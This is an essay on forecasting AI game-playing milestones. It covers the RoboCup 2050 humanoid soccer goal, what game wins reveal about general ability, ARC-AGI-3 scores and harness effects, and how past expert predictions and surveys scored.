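Paetzel-Prüsmann, Rossi and Keijsers (2023), in *Current and Future Challenges in Humanoid Robotics*, surveyed 39 people in the RoboCup community. The median respondent expected the first full game between humanoid robots and people in 2040. Answers ranged from 2025 to 2100, apart from one of 9999. For a game in 2050, 27 respondents expected the humans to win, eight expected the robots to win, and four expected a draw. Fourteen thought the robots would not score.

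Only eight of the 39 respondents named the robots as the likely winners, so most of the people working towards the goal expected to miss it. That share shouldn't be read as a 21% chance of a robot win, because someone who gives robots a 45% chance would still name the humans. The respondents also answered before cheap, capable humanoids spread through the league. They ranked locomotion as the hardest problem, but it has since seen the fastest progress. Peter Stone, then RoboCup's president, told the BBC that a win by 2050 was plausible but he wouldn't bet much either way.

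### Before 2050, or after?

The main argument for an earlier date is that the hardware has changed quickly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical, Model-Based System for High-Performance Humanoid Soccer*, describe the adult-sized robot they designed themselves to win RoboCup 2024. Two years later, 38 of the 59 humanoid teams used robots from Booster. Teams that buy their robots can spend their time on software and share improvements, and a better robot from the manufacturer can help dozens of teams at once. But relying on one supplier also means that if Booster builds only child-sized robots, most of the league will play with those.

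Robot soccer could also change a lot in the 24 years between the Incheon game and 2050. In 2002, 24 years before that game, RoboCup's first humanoid competition had only limited challenges and no full soccer game. Robots may not need to match people at everything, because they can wirelessly tell each other exactly where they are, and a team can train in simulation for the equivalent of many human careers. If self-play works as well on full-size robots as Skild AI hopes, they could be good enough to meet the goal in the 2030s.

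Robots may miss the 2050 goal because the remaining problems differ from those they have just solved. A robot can practise running alone, but it needs strong opponents to learn to tackle and keep its balance when challenged. The best human players would be scarce and expensive practice partners, and simulators are weakest at modelling messy physical contact. The robot would also have to keep this up for 90 minutes on wet grass. Even if a team were good enough, FIFA, the world champions and their insurers would have to accept the robots' bodies, sensors and safety.

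As with StarCraft, the forecast depends on whether anyone holds the match as well as on how well the machines play. Robots will probably be able to win by 2050, given how fast they are improving and how much time is left, and a 75% chance seems reasonable. It is less certain that the match will happen, although it would attract a huge audience and plenty of sponsors. Assuming a 60% chance that it is held if the robots are good enough, the overall chance of a robot win is 45%, well above what the 2023 survey suggests.

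Games against people over the next decade should change that estimate a lot. If robots beat a good adult amateur team on a full-size pitch by 2035, they would have 15 years to reach the top level, and meeting the 2050 goal would look likely. If they still can't beat such a team by 2042, they will almost certainly miss the 2050 date.

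## What a win at one game shows about AI in general

A robot team that beat the World Cup winners would certainly be good at soccer. Many people would also take the win as a sign that robots could soon do most physical work. That conclusion depends on an argument that people have applied to games since the first chess programs:

1. The game demands a general ability, such as planning.
2. The machine won because it has that ability.
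3. The ability carries over to other tasks.

### Chess without general intelligence

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter, in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, expected that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. This was a reasonable guess because the only strong chess players anyone had seen were people, who used the same memory and judgment in the rest of their lives.

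Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining around 200 million positions a second. A person can examine only a few positions and has to plan, but a fast enough machine can replace most of that planning with search. Deep Blue could only play chess, and the same is true of Stockfish.

Most games also demand several abilities at once. Volz and Naujoks point out that games don't map clearly to abilities, so we can't tell from a win which ability produced it. They suggest using a set of tasks that share only the ability of interest and require different amounts of it. For working memory, the tasks could require players to remember more and more items. A program that does well across the whole set probably has the ability.

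### Wins that came from something else

Even when human players need an ability to win a game, a machine may win without it. AlphaStar probably beat MaNa at StarCraft II through speed rather than better decisions. The ring attack on KataGo suggests that the program had learned patterns that usually go with safe groups of stones, without learning what makes a group safe.

The same problem affects puzzles. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet released ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle was different, so memorising answers would not help. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that when the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 with a prompt containing only numbers, the model correctly matched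 3 with green and 6 with magenta in its reasoning. The foundation concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. A laboratory can also generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them, which leaves the model much less to work out during the test.

Bayes' rule shows how much a win should change a forecaster's mind:

new odds that the system has the ability = old odds × P(win if it has the ability) / P(win if it lacks the ability).

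A game is a good test of general ability only if it is hard to win without that ability. Suppose a forecaster gives a system a 10% chance of having a general ability to plan, and thinks it would win 90% of the time with that ability. If a specialised program without the ability would win 80% of the time, a win raises the estimate only to 11%. If a system without the ability would win just 5% of the time, a win raises it to 67%. By 1997, chess was close to the first case, where a specialised program would usually win.

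### Methods that carried over

Chollet argues that developers can bring a machine to almost any level at a fixed game by giving it enough practice or built-in knowledge, so its level is little evidence of how well it would learn something else. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

Defenders of game milestones can accept all this and still argue that the methods carry over, even if the programs don't. AlphaGo can't do mathematics, but DeepMind adapted to it the self-play, neural networks and search that it had developed for Go and chess. In 2022 its program AlphaTensor treated the multiplication of matrices (grids of numbers) as a single-player game and found some procedures faster than those already known. In 2024 AlphaProof used a similar approach to solve three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI trained its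 Dota 2 program with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, and later used it to train language models to follow instructions.

Other methods have spread less widely. Monte Carlo tree search won many AI competitions in the decade after its invention, but Volz and Naujoks found in 2020 that it had no similar effect on the commercial games industry. They suggested that studios with tight budgets could not tell in advance whether it would be worth the cost.

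A forecaster should therefore ask what the winning method needs. AlphaZero's method needs a precise goal, an automatic way to check results and an enormous number of attempts. Formal mathematics meets all three needs, since a computer can check a proof, but running a school or negotiating a treaty meets none. A win at Go was therefore good evidence about future progress in mathematics but not in politics.

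### Little practice and unfamiliar games

Sample efficiency is how much a system achieves for a given amount of practice. By this measure, the early Atari results look much less impressive. Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames of play to beat the human baseline on all 57 games. At 60 frames per second, that is about 42 years of play, while the human testers practiced each game for about two hours.

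The gap narrowed quickly. In 2022 DeepMind cut the experience needed by a factor of about 200, to roughly eleven weeks of play. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero had a median score slightly above the human baseline across 26 Atari games, after two hours of play on each.

In its surveys, AI Impacts asks researchers when AI will be able to do two game-playing tasks with limited practice. The first is to outperform human novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play and with no game-specific knowledge. The second is to play a randomly selected computer game, including difficult ones, about as well as a novice after less than ten minutes of play, though the system may train on other games first, as a human novice probably has. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that included such questions.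 The combined forecasts gave both tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

Random selection makes the second item a much better test of general ability, because developers can't prepare for one particular game or choose one that suits their method. But the item is hard to judge, because somebody has to decide which games are in the pool.

Metaculus combined a game with other tests in its question about "weakly general" AI, which it opened in 2020. A single system has to:

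- pass a Turing test, in which judges talk to it and to a person by text and try to tell which is which;
- score at least 90% on a set of sentences in which it must work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

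The system must also be able to explain its answers or describe what it is doing in the game, which rules out combining four separate programs. Montezuma's Revenge is the only part of the test that requires the system to learn by acting. The game's hero has to climb ladders, dodge a skull and fetch a key before earning any points, so a program that tries random moves almost never receives a reward, and DeepMind's first Atari system scored zero.

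The game was a good test for the programs of 2020, which learned it from scratch. It is a weaker test of language models, because it came out in 1984 and their training data probably includes guides to it. A model could explore the rooms quickly by following instructions from those guides, which would meet the 100-hour limit without showing that the model learns efficiently.

### Pokémon and the Kaggle Game Arena

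Language models began playing whole video games in public in 2025. In Pokémon, the player explores a large map, trains creatures and defeats eight gym leaders before the final battles. The game waits for the player's next move, so a slow model can still finish it.

To play a game, a model needs a harness, which is software that passes it the state of the game and carries out its moves. In February 2025 Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the screen, a simple memory and a way to press buttons, and the model beat three gym leaders in Pokémon Red. That May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, but its harness also read information about the map from the game's memory and provided helpers for finding routes and solving puzzles. Gemini's first run took about 800 hours, compared with perhaps 30 for a person, although much of that was spent waiting for the model to respond.

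By mid-2026 models needed less help. According to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 finished a later version, Pokémon FireRed, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol had also beaten FireRed. These runs are good evidence that models can pursue a goal through thousands of steps, but weaker evidence of learning, because the web is full of Pokémon guides.

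Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, launched its Game Arena in August 2025 to have language models play each other. The first event was a chess knockout between eight models. Each received the position as text, could not use a chess program, and lost the game if it kept proposing illegal moves. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, estimated o3's rating at about 1200, below an average club player. Kimi K2 could repeat openings from its training data but soon lost track of the pieces, and it lost all four of its games within a few moves because it could not find a legal move. Kaggle later added poker and Werewolf, in which players discuss who among them is secretly a werewolf.

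Those chess results are 16 months old and come from much weaker models than today's. Whether a model may write code also matters more now, because a current model could build a chess program and let it choose the moves. A question about whether a language model can beat a grandmaster should specify whether the model may do this.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation tried to remove the advantage a model gets from having read a game's guide. It set up a studio and made 135 small games for its next test, ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026. The screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* quotes in full the model's first instruction about its task: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

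The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players can use only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They also checked that the games differed, treating two as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions put together. They aimed for levels that random moves would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries. Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and mostly rely on different rules.

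A model earns more for finishing a level in fewer actions. The score for each level is

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the median number for people who completed the level. A model can earn a small bonus for beating the median. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, they have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A model that finishes the first three levels with twice as many actions as people earns a quarter of the credit for each, so it scores 0.25 × 6/15, or 10%, for the game. A low score can therefore come from a model that solved many levels slowly.

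*Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public who tried ARC Prize's games in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt per game and received the same information as the models. ARC Prize calls the games 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people completed each one. Across the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players completed one game, while only two of 14 completed another. A model that scores 100% therefore does much better than the average participant.

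When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two later models. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July. Later that month, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% and solved five games that no model had solved before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, less than six months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

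The table compares each model's score in ARC Prize's standard harness with its best score. The figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and *Results*, and from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
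| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

### How much of the win belongs to the harness

In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. For GPT-6 Astra's higher score, ARC Prize used what it calls a provider adapter, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. The adapter made more difference than the level of reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% without the adapter at maximum effort.

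The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to comparing the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different test. That is a fair complaint about the size of the jump, but comparing 7.8% with 62.7% is closer to like for like and still shows a very large improvement in two months.

But the adapter did not play the game for the model. People remember what they were thinking one move earlier, so a test that erases the model's earlier thinking puts it at a disadvantage. Chollet took a similar view in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts settings that every customer can use and that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, but rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the test. The adapter score better reflects what a system can do, while the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

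A high score achieved with a harness built for the test is much weaker evidence of general ability. In an early trial on one version of a public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed around a few of the games. In another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They reached 99% on the public games in July, when the best official score was below 10% or had just reached 30%. If a model's first attempt at a game scored below 80, they ran the game again with a second model and kept the better result.

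Good engineering can also make up for a weaker model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that ran an open model on one graphics card, without internet access. The system tested its guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves, and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code in files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's 2026 competition, which Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. In systems like this, some of the planning comes from people who knew what kind of game to expect.

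GPT-6 Astra's notes are good evidence that it worked out the rules. ARC Prize found that the model invented a shorthand for the objects in each game, how they affected each other and which moves to make next. When it could also write code, it built a maze solver for one game, then added programs for fighting guards and predicting where patrols would go. It checked these predictions against what it saw.

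It also learned from less experience than people did. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even after they could finish the games, but this held only for systems that rely on brute force. People are still much cheaper, at roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each.

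ARC Prize does not consider GPT-6 Astra a general intelligence that can learn anything a person can. The games have fixed rules, clear endings and no time pressure, while outside them people often have to decide for themselves what is worth doing. A laboratory could also have trained its models on thousands of its own games in the same format, which would make the private games more familiar than they look. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

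### Solving open problems but failing simple games

By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, but it scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can finish in minutes. OpenAI attributed much of the low score to lost memory. Keeping the model's reasoning between moves and condensing long conversations roughly tripled its score. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings. Eight of the 11 people who tried that game finished it.

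Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the tripled score was still far below the human level. *ARC-AGI-3* offers another explanation, which is that reasoning models do best where they have plenty of background knowledge and where a computer can check their answers during training. Mathematics meets both conditions. A mathematics problem also states its goal, while a player of these games has to discover what counts as winning. People find the mathematics harder because it takes years of study, but a model has already learned that material in training.

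This gap has nearly closed for the leading models. OpenAI's models have solved the forced Navier–Stokes problem and score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra still scores only 70% in the standard harness, so it remains worse at keeping useful notes than its mathematical ability would suggest.

The gap is still wide for some other recent models. ARC Prize lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, from November 2026, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's October version of V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% on the same two tests. Both models can find a rule when given examples, but do badly when they have to explore to find it. Kimi K2 failed in a different way when it made illegal chess moves in 2025, because it had read the rules and only needed to keep track of the board.

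AI has advanced in mathematics faster than researchers expected. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, but expected it to learn Atari games quickly within ten. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes three years after the survey. Forecasters who treat games as an early step toward harder intellectual work can therefore get the order wrong, especially when the harder work can be checked automatically and the game comes without instructions.

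## Predictions by individual researchers and how they turned out

In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected a computer to become chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Later researchers expected Go to take longer than it did, and predictions made since 2019 about video games have again been too optimistic. These famous remarks are a biased sample, though, and researchers who published whole lists of forecasts did better.

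### Nine dated predictions

| Date | Forecaster | Claim | Reasoning | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell | A computer will be chess champion within ten years | Programs using rules of thumb had begun to prove theorems | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | 30 years too early |
| 1968 | John McCarthy and Donald Michie | A program will beat David Levy at chess within ten years | Fast early progress in AI | Deep Thought beat Levy in 1989 | 11 years too early |
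| 1997 | Piet Hut | Go may take a hundred years | A beginner could soon beat the best programs | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 81 years too late |
| About 2004 | Jonathan Schaeffer | No Go win in his lifetime | Not given | Same | Too late, but he gave no date |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | A champion-level Go machine within ten years | Deep Blue's brute-force search would work for Go | Same | None |
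| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | Maybe ten years for Go | His program still needed a four-stone handicap | Same | 8 years too late |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling | Superhuman Go within five years at most | Not given | Same | None |
| 2017 | Miles Brundage | 50% chance that AI beats a StarCraft professional by the end of 2018 | Better learning methods, more hardware and more researchers | AlphaStar won in December 2018 | None |
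| 2020 | Zhou Hang | AI will beat the best esports players in about three years | Programs still imitated people but were improving | Not achieved in StarCraft II | Over 3 years too early |

Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". They clearly meant that a program would play well enough to win, but in 1967 the best one, MIT's Mac Hack, played like an ordinary club player. A strict judge could still say that the forecast never applied, because the official championship has never admitted computers.

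Levy's bet was much easier to settle because everyone knew the opponent and the deadline, and Levy had a reason to play. Levy, the Scottish chess champion, bet McCarthy and Michie, two leading AI researchers, that no program would beat him in a match by August 1978. He won the bet when he beat the program Chess 4.7 by 3½–1½.

According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*, Hut, an astrophysicist who played Go, told the New York Times that it "may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. Go programs were very weak in 1997, but that was poor evidence about the next hundred years, a longer period than computers had existed.

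Rémi Coulom wrote Crazy Stone, one of the best Go programs of its time. In 2014, a Wired reporter asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. He answered "maybe ten years" but added that he did not like making predictions. The size of his error depends slightly on which win counts, because AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five months before it beat Lee Sedol.

Feng-hsiung Hsu, a key designer of Deep Blue, correctly predicted when a computer would master Go but was wrong about how. Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* reported that he proposed to use brute force, whereas AlphaGo relied on neural networks to avoid examining most moves. His forecast scores well if judged only by the date, but his reasoning would have been a bad guide to which project to watch.

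Four of the nine predictions were for ten years. The waits turned out to be about 40, 21, 8 and 2 years, so a prediction of ten years was almost no guide to the actual wait. Perhaps researchers say "ten years" when they think something is possible but can't yet see how to do it.

Measuring errors in years also makes long-range forecasts look worse than short-range ones. Hut was wrong by 81 years and Coulom by eight, but each overestimated the wait by a factor of about five. Simon and Newell underestimated the wait by a factor of four.

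### The Shanghai forecast

At a conference in Shanghai in July 2020, Zhou, a former StarCraft II champion working for the AI company SenseTime, said that AI would beat the world's best players in about three years. His colleague Yan Junjie argued that machines respond almost instantly and improve exponentially, while human ability is relatively fixed. Yan also made an untestable prediction, suggesting that a machine with an IQ of 100 might have one of 10,000 five years later.

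The claim was vague enough to be partly right. Sixth Tone's *The Next Frontier for Mind-Blowing AI* reported it as a claim about the best competitive gamers in general, and Sony AI's GT Sophy reached superhuman level at Gran Turismo, an esport, in 2022. But in StarCraft II, the game Zhou knew best, no program had beaten the top players in a fair match by July 2023.

Sixth Tone also wrote that AlphaStar had won 99.8% of its games against people. It had actually ranked above 99.8% of players, which is much less impressive, and it still trailed the best professionals. Anyone who confused the two figures would naturally have expected that gap to close soon, because a program that lost only one game in 500 would have little left to achieve.

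### Which predictions people remember

People quote Simon and Newell's predictions because they were so wrong. Correct forecasts rarely make good stories, and people forget most forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016) examined the common view that AI researchers have repeatedly overpromised, and concluded that people often exaggerate the hype in the best-known early predictions.

Forecasts about Go were wrong in the other direction, as AI beat a champion sooner than predicted. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported that many people had expected this to take at least another ten years, and CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* also gave ten years or so as the general expectation. David Fotland, who had written a Go program, called AlphaGo's leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented".

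Brundage, who studies AI policy and forecasting, objected that nobody had rigorously surveyed experts on the question. Before AlphaGo's win, he and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic. Bowling, who led the team that essentially solved limit hold'em, had told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most. Journalists could have told a different story by quoting Bowling instead of Coulom.

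The table above has the same problem because its rows come from remarks that somebody thought worth repeating. The share of correct predictions in it therefore doesn't measure how well experts forecast. A fairer test would use forecasters who wrote down a whole set of predictions before knowing which would fail.

### Sixteen games in 2000

In *Which games will survive?* (1991), Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg sorted 16 games into five groups by how well they expected programs to play them in 2000. They made these predictions around the time of the 1990 Computer Olympiad, a tournament for game-playing programs. Tsan-sheng Hsu reproduces the list and gives later results for most of the games.

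| Predicted level in 2000 | Right | Wrong or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | Connect Four, Qubic, nine men's morris, go-moku | Awari (solved in 2002) |
| Better than any human | Checkers, Othello, Scrabble | Renju (solved in 2000); backgammon (roughly level with the best humans) |
| Equal to the best human | Chess | 10×10 draughts (unclear) |
| Grandmaster | None | 9×9 Go, Chinese chess, bridge |
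| Amateur | 19×19 Go | None |

Nine of the 16 predictions were right. Those for awari, 9×9 Go, Chinese chess and bridge were too optimistic, and the one for renju, a variant of go-moku, was too pessimistic. The outcomes of the other two are too uncertain to score. In draughts, for example, a former world champion still beat a leading program in 2012, but with only one win and five draws.

The score slightly overstates the forecasters' accuracy, because researchers had already solved Connect Four and Qubic by 1990. Without those two games, the forecasters got seven out of 14 right, which is still good for a ten-year forecast with five possible answers.

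Whether the predictions for the grandmaster group were right depends on how "grandmaster" is defined. Hsu defined a grandmaster program as one that beats most human players. Chinese chess programs might have met that standard by 2000, but they did not reach a high professional level until about 2007. The bridge prediction was more clearly wrong, since even in 2022 the program NooK had beaten champions at only part of the game.

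Allis and his colleagues were about nine years too early in their prediction for 9×9 Go, which is played on a smaller board that beginners use. According to IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, a program named Fuego first beat a world-class professional on that board without a handicap in August 2009. Experts have therefore not always been too pessimistic about Go.

### How size and structure shaped the lists

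Jaap van den Herik returned to the subject in 2002 with two other colleagues. Their survey sorted games by both the number of positions and the size of the game tree, to show which methods might solve them:

| Positions | Game tree | Example | What could solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Small | Connect Four | Any method |
| Few | Large | Nine men's morris | Storing the result of every position |
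| Many | Small | Go-moku | Expert knowledge, such as how to search for threats |
| Many | Large | 19×19 Go | No known method |

They also found that a game is easier to solve if moving first gives a large advantage. The first player needs only one winning move, while the second player needs an answer to every possible move.

These ideas explain why awari was solved two years later than predicted. According to Hsu, the largest game that researchers could solve by listing every position had about 10^11 positions in 1994 and 10^13 in 2007. If that limit grew at a steady rate, it would have reached 10^12, roughly the number of positions in awari, in mid-2000. The prediction was therefore reasonable but left no room for delay.

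The 1990 list correctly predicted that programs would do better at Othello than at draughts, although Othello has a slightly larger game tree. One Othello move can change the colour of much of the board, which makes it hard for people to look ahead.

In the 2002 survey, Van den Herik and his colleagues also predicted that by 2010 programs would have solved awari, checkers and Othello, would play 9×9 Go as well as the world champion, and would still be amateurs at 19×19 Go. Researchers solved awari later in 2002 and checkers in 2007, but they didn't solve Othello until 2023. The prediction for 9×9 Go was probably right, though in 2010 the evidence was still only a few games. The best programs at 19×19 Go had reached the lowest of the stronger amateur grades by then, as predicted.

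The prediction of "amateur" strength in 19×19 Go is too broad to score much more finely than right or wrong. "Amateur" covers everyone from a beginner to a player just below professional level, so the forecast would have been right whether programs had stalled or nearly caught up with professionals. It came true even though Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, transformed Go programs.

### Brundage's forecasts for 2016 and 2017

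Brundage gave probabilities for many of his predictions, so they can be scored more exactly. Before AlphaGo played Lee in March 2016, he gave it a 65% chance of winning. He also gave a 90% chance that the match would end 4–1 or 5–0, whoever won. AlphaGo won 4–1.

That spring he fitted linear and exponential trends to past Atari results and predicted that the best program's median score across several dozen games would end the year at about 190% to 250%. On this scale, random play scores 0% and a professional tester scores 100%. Of two DeepMind results late that year, one fell near the bottom of the range and the other near the top.

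In January 2017 Brundage published a longer list with a confidence level for each item. A year later, Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, judged the results with help from two specialists. Eight of the items that he could score concerned games:

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Confidence | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | True (434%) | 0.04 |
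| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | True (434%) | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Score above 120% at Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Mean and median above 120% in Labyrinth, a set of 3D games | 60% | True (165% and 133.5%) | 0.16 |
| No human beats AlphaGo in a five-game match | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| Deep learning in one of the top three StarCraft tournament programs | 60% | False (fourth place) | 0.36 |
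| A program matches an earlier Atari system using 5% as much data | 70% | True | 0.09 |

His Brier score on these eight items is 0.18, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. His confidence levels add up to 5.5 expected successes, and he got six, so his confidence was about right.

Brundage did worse outside games. His three other scored forecasts average 0.28, because he wrongly expected AI to essentially solve speech recognition and to make a striking advance in applying skills from one task to another. He reported 0.22 for the whole list, but his sum included an item he had said he would leave out. Without it, the score is 0.21.

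His good score on games depends heavily on how he worded the Atari forecasts. The 434% score came from Ape-X, a system that used far more computing power than earlier ones. Rainbow, the best comparable system without that extra power, reached only 223%. Marc Bellemare, the Atari specialist who helped judge the results, thought all three score forecasts would have failed if they had required equal computing power. Changing those verdicts would raise the Brier score on games from 0.18 to 0.31, which is worse than assigning every forecast a 50% probability.

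Brundage noticed that his forecasts from numerical trends did better than those based on the views of a few optimistic experts or on how fashionable a field was. Every forecast he got wrong overestimated progress. He pointed out that this was partly because a forecast such as "above 120%" has no upper limit, so it can only be wrong if progress is too slow.

Some of his errors were small. A deep learning program came fourth in the StarCraft tournament, one place lower than he had predicted. His prediction for Montezuma's Revenge was at most a few years early, since Grace recorded that Agent57 had beaten the human baseline by 2020.

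His forecast about a StarCraft professional had a later deadline, so he did not score it in the review. By the time of the review, he had turned it into a bet. AlphaStar's first wins came just before the deadline, but DeepMind had not yet announced them, so anyone settling the question on New Year's Day from public information would have got it wrong.

### Why the errors changed direction

A missing method is a better explanation for Go than for chess. Shannon had described how to search for a chess move in 1950, and Deep Blue won with a much faster, more refined version of the same idea. Simon and Newell mainly lacked computing power. If Mac Hack had a rating of about 1500 in 1967 and programs gained 50 points a year, the average over the following decades, they would have reached Kasparov's 2800 in 1993. Nobody knew that rate in 1957, but ten years was very little time to build fast enough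 machines.

Forecasts about Go were too early or too late depending on whether forecasters expected somebody to find a new method. The 1990 list was too early because it assumed steady progress on the 9×9 board, but programs stayed weak until Monte Carlo tree search. Schaeffer, who led the checkers program Chinook, was too pessimistic. In about 2004 he didn't expect a Go win in his lifetime, but the new search method changed his mind, and by 2014 he told IEEE Spectrum that one might come soon.

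In 2014, Schaeffer and his co-authors expected programs to catch up by adding some Go knowledge to random play. They did not mention neural networks, which AlphaGo would use two years later. Brundage made a better forecast in January 2015, predicting that DeepMind would probably make big progress on Go within two years. He had seen early results from late 2014 in which a neural network chose strong moves. Forecasters who read the research could therefore have found the method more than a year before AlphaGo beat Lee.

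A sudden rise in funding explains part of Coulom's error. He was judging the pace of very small teams, before DeepMind's much larger team joined in. Funding also helps explain why Brundage was right about StarCraft, since DeepMind and Blizzard had announced their project two months before his forecast. It explains Hut's remark much less well, because even a rich laboratory would have struggled to master Go in 1997 without the method or fast enough computers.

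Loss of interest is a plausible explanation only for the video games. Programmers kept improving chess and Go programs long after beating the champions, partly because a hobbyist can do useful work on an ordinary computer. AlphaStar cost far too much for a hobbyist to train, so progress depended on a company being willing to pay. Yan said in Shanghai that SenseTime worked on games to improve decision-making for uses such as self-driving cars. A company with that aim can stop once it has learned what it needs, even if its program hasn't beaten the champion.

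We can't be sure that lack of interest was the main problem, because AlphaStar also had weaknesses that more training might not have fixed. Still, GT Sophy, the exception, fits this explanation. Sony publishes Gran Turismo, so it had a commercial reason to keep working on the program, and it later put a version into the game for customers to race against.

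## Expert surveys and prediction platforms and how they scored

Survey results include every answer, not just the predictions that people found worth repeating. In May and June 2016, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would manage 32 tasks, eight of which involved playing a game or running a race. By February 2023, AI had clearly managed only one of the eight, fewer than the respondents expected. The forecast for the race was almost exactly right. Respondents gave even odds that a two-legged robot could beat the fastest people over 5 km by 2026, and in April 2026 a robot ran a half marathon at a faster pace than the fastest people run 5 km.

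### Who answered, and what "feasible" meant

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences to take its surveys. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported the 2016 results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Two members of that team, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, ran a similar survey with other colleagues in 2019. The newest results, from 2024, are in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

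| Survey | Who received an invitation | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at two conferences, NIPS and ICML, in 2015 | 352 |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | Authors at the same two conferences in 2018 | 296 with usable forecasts |
| 2022 | A random half of the authors at those conferences in 2021 | 738 |
| 2023 | Authors at six leading conferences and journals in 2022 | 2,778 |
| 2024 | Authors at leading AI venues | 1,580 |

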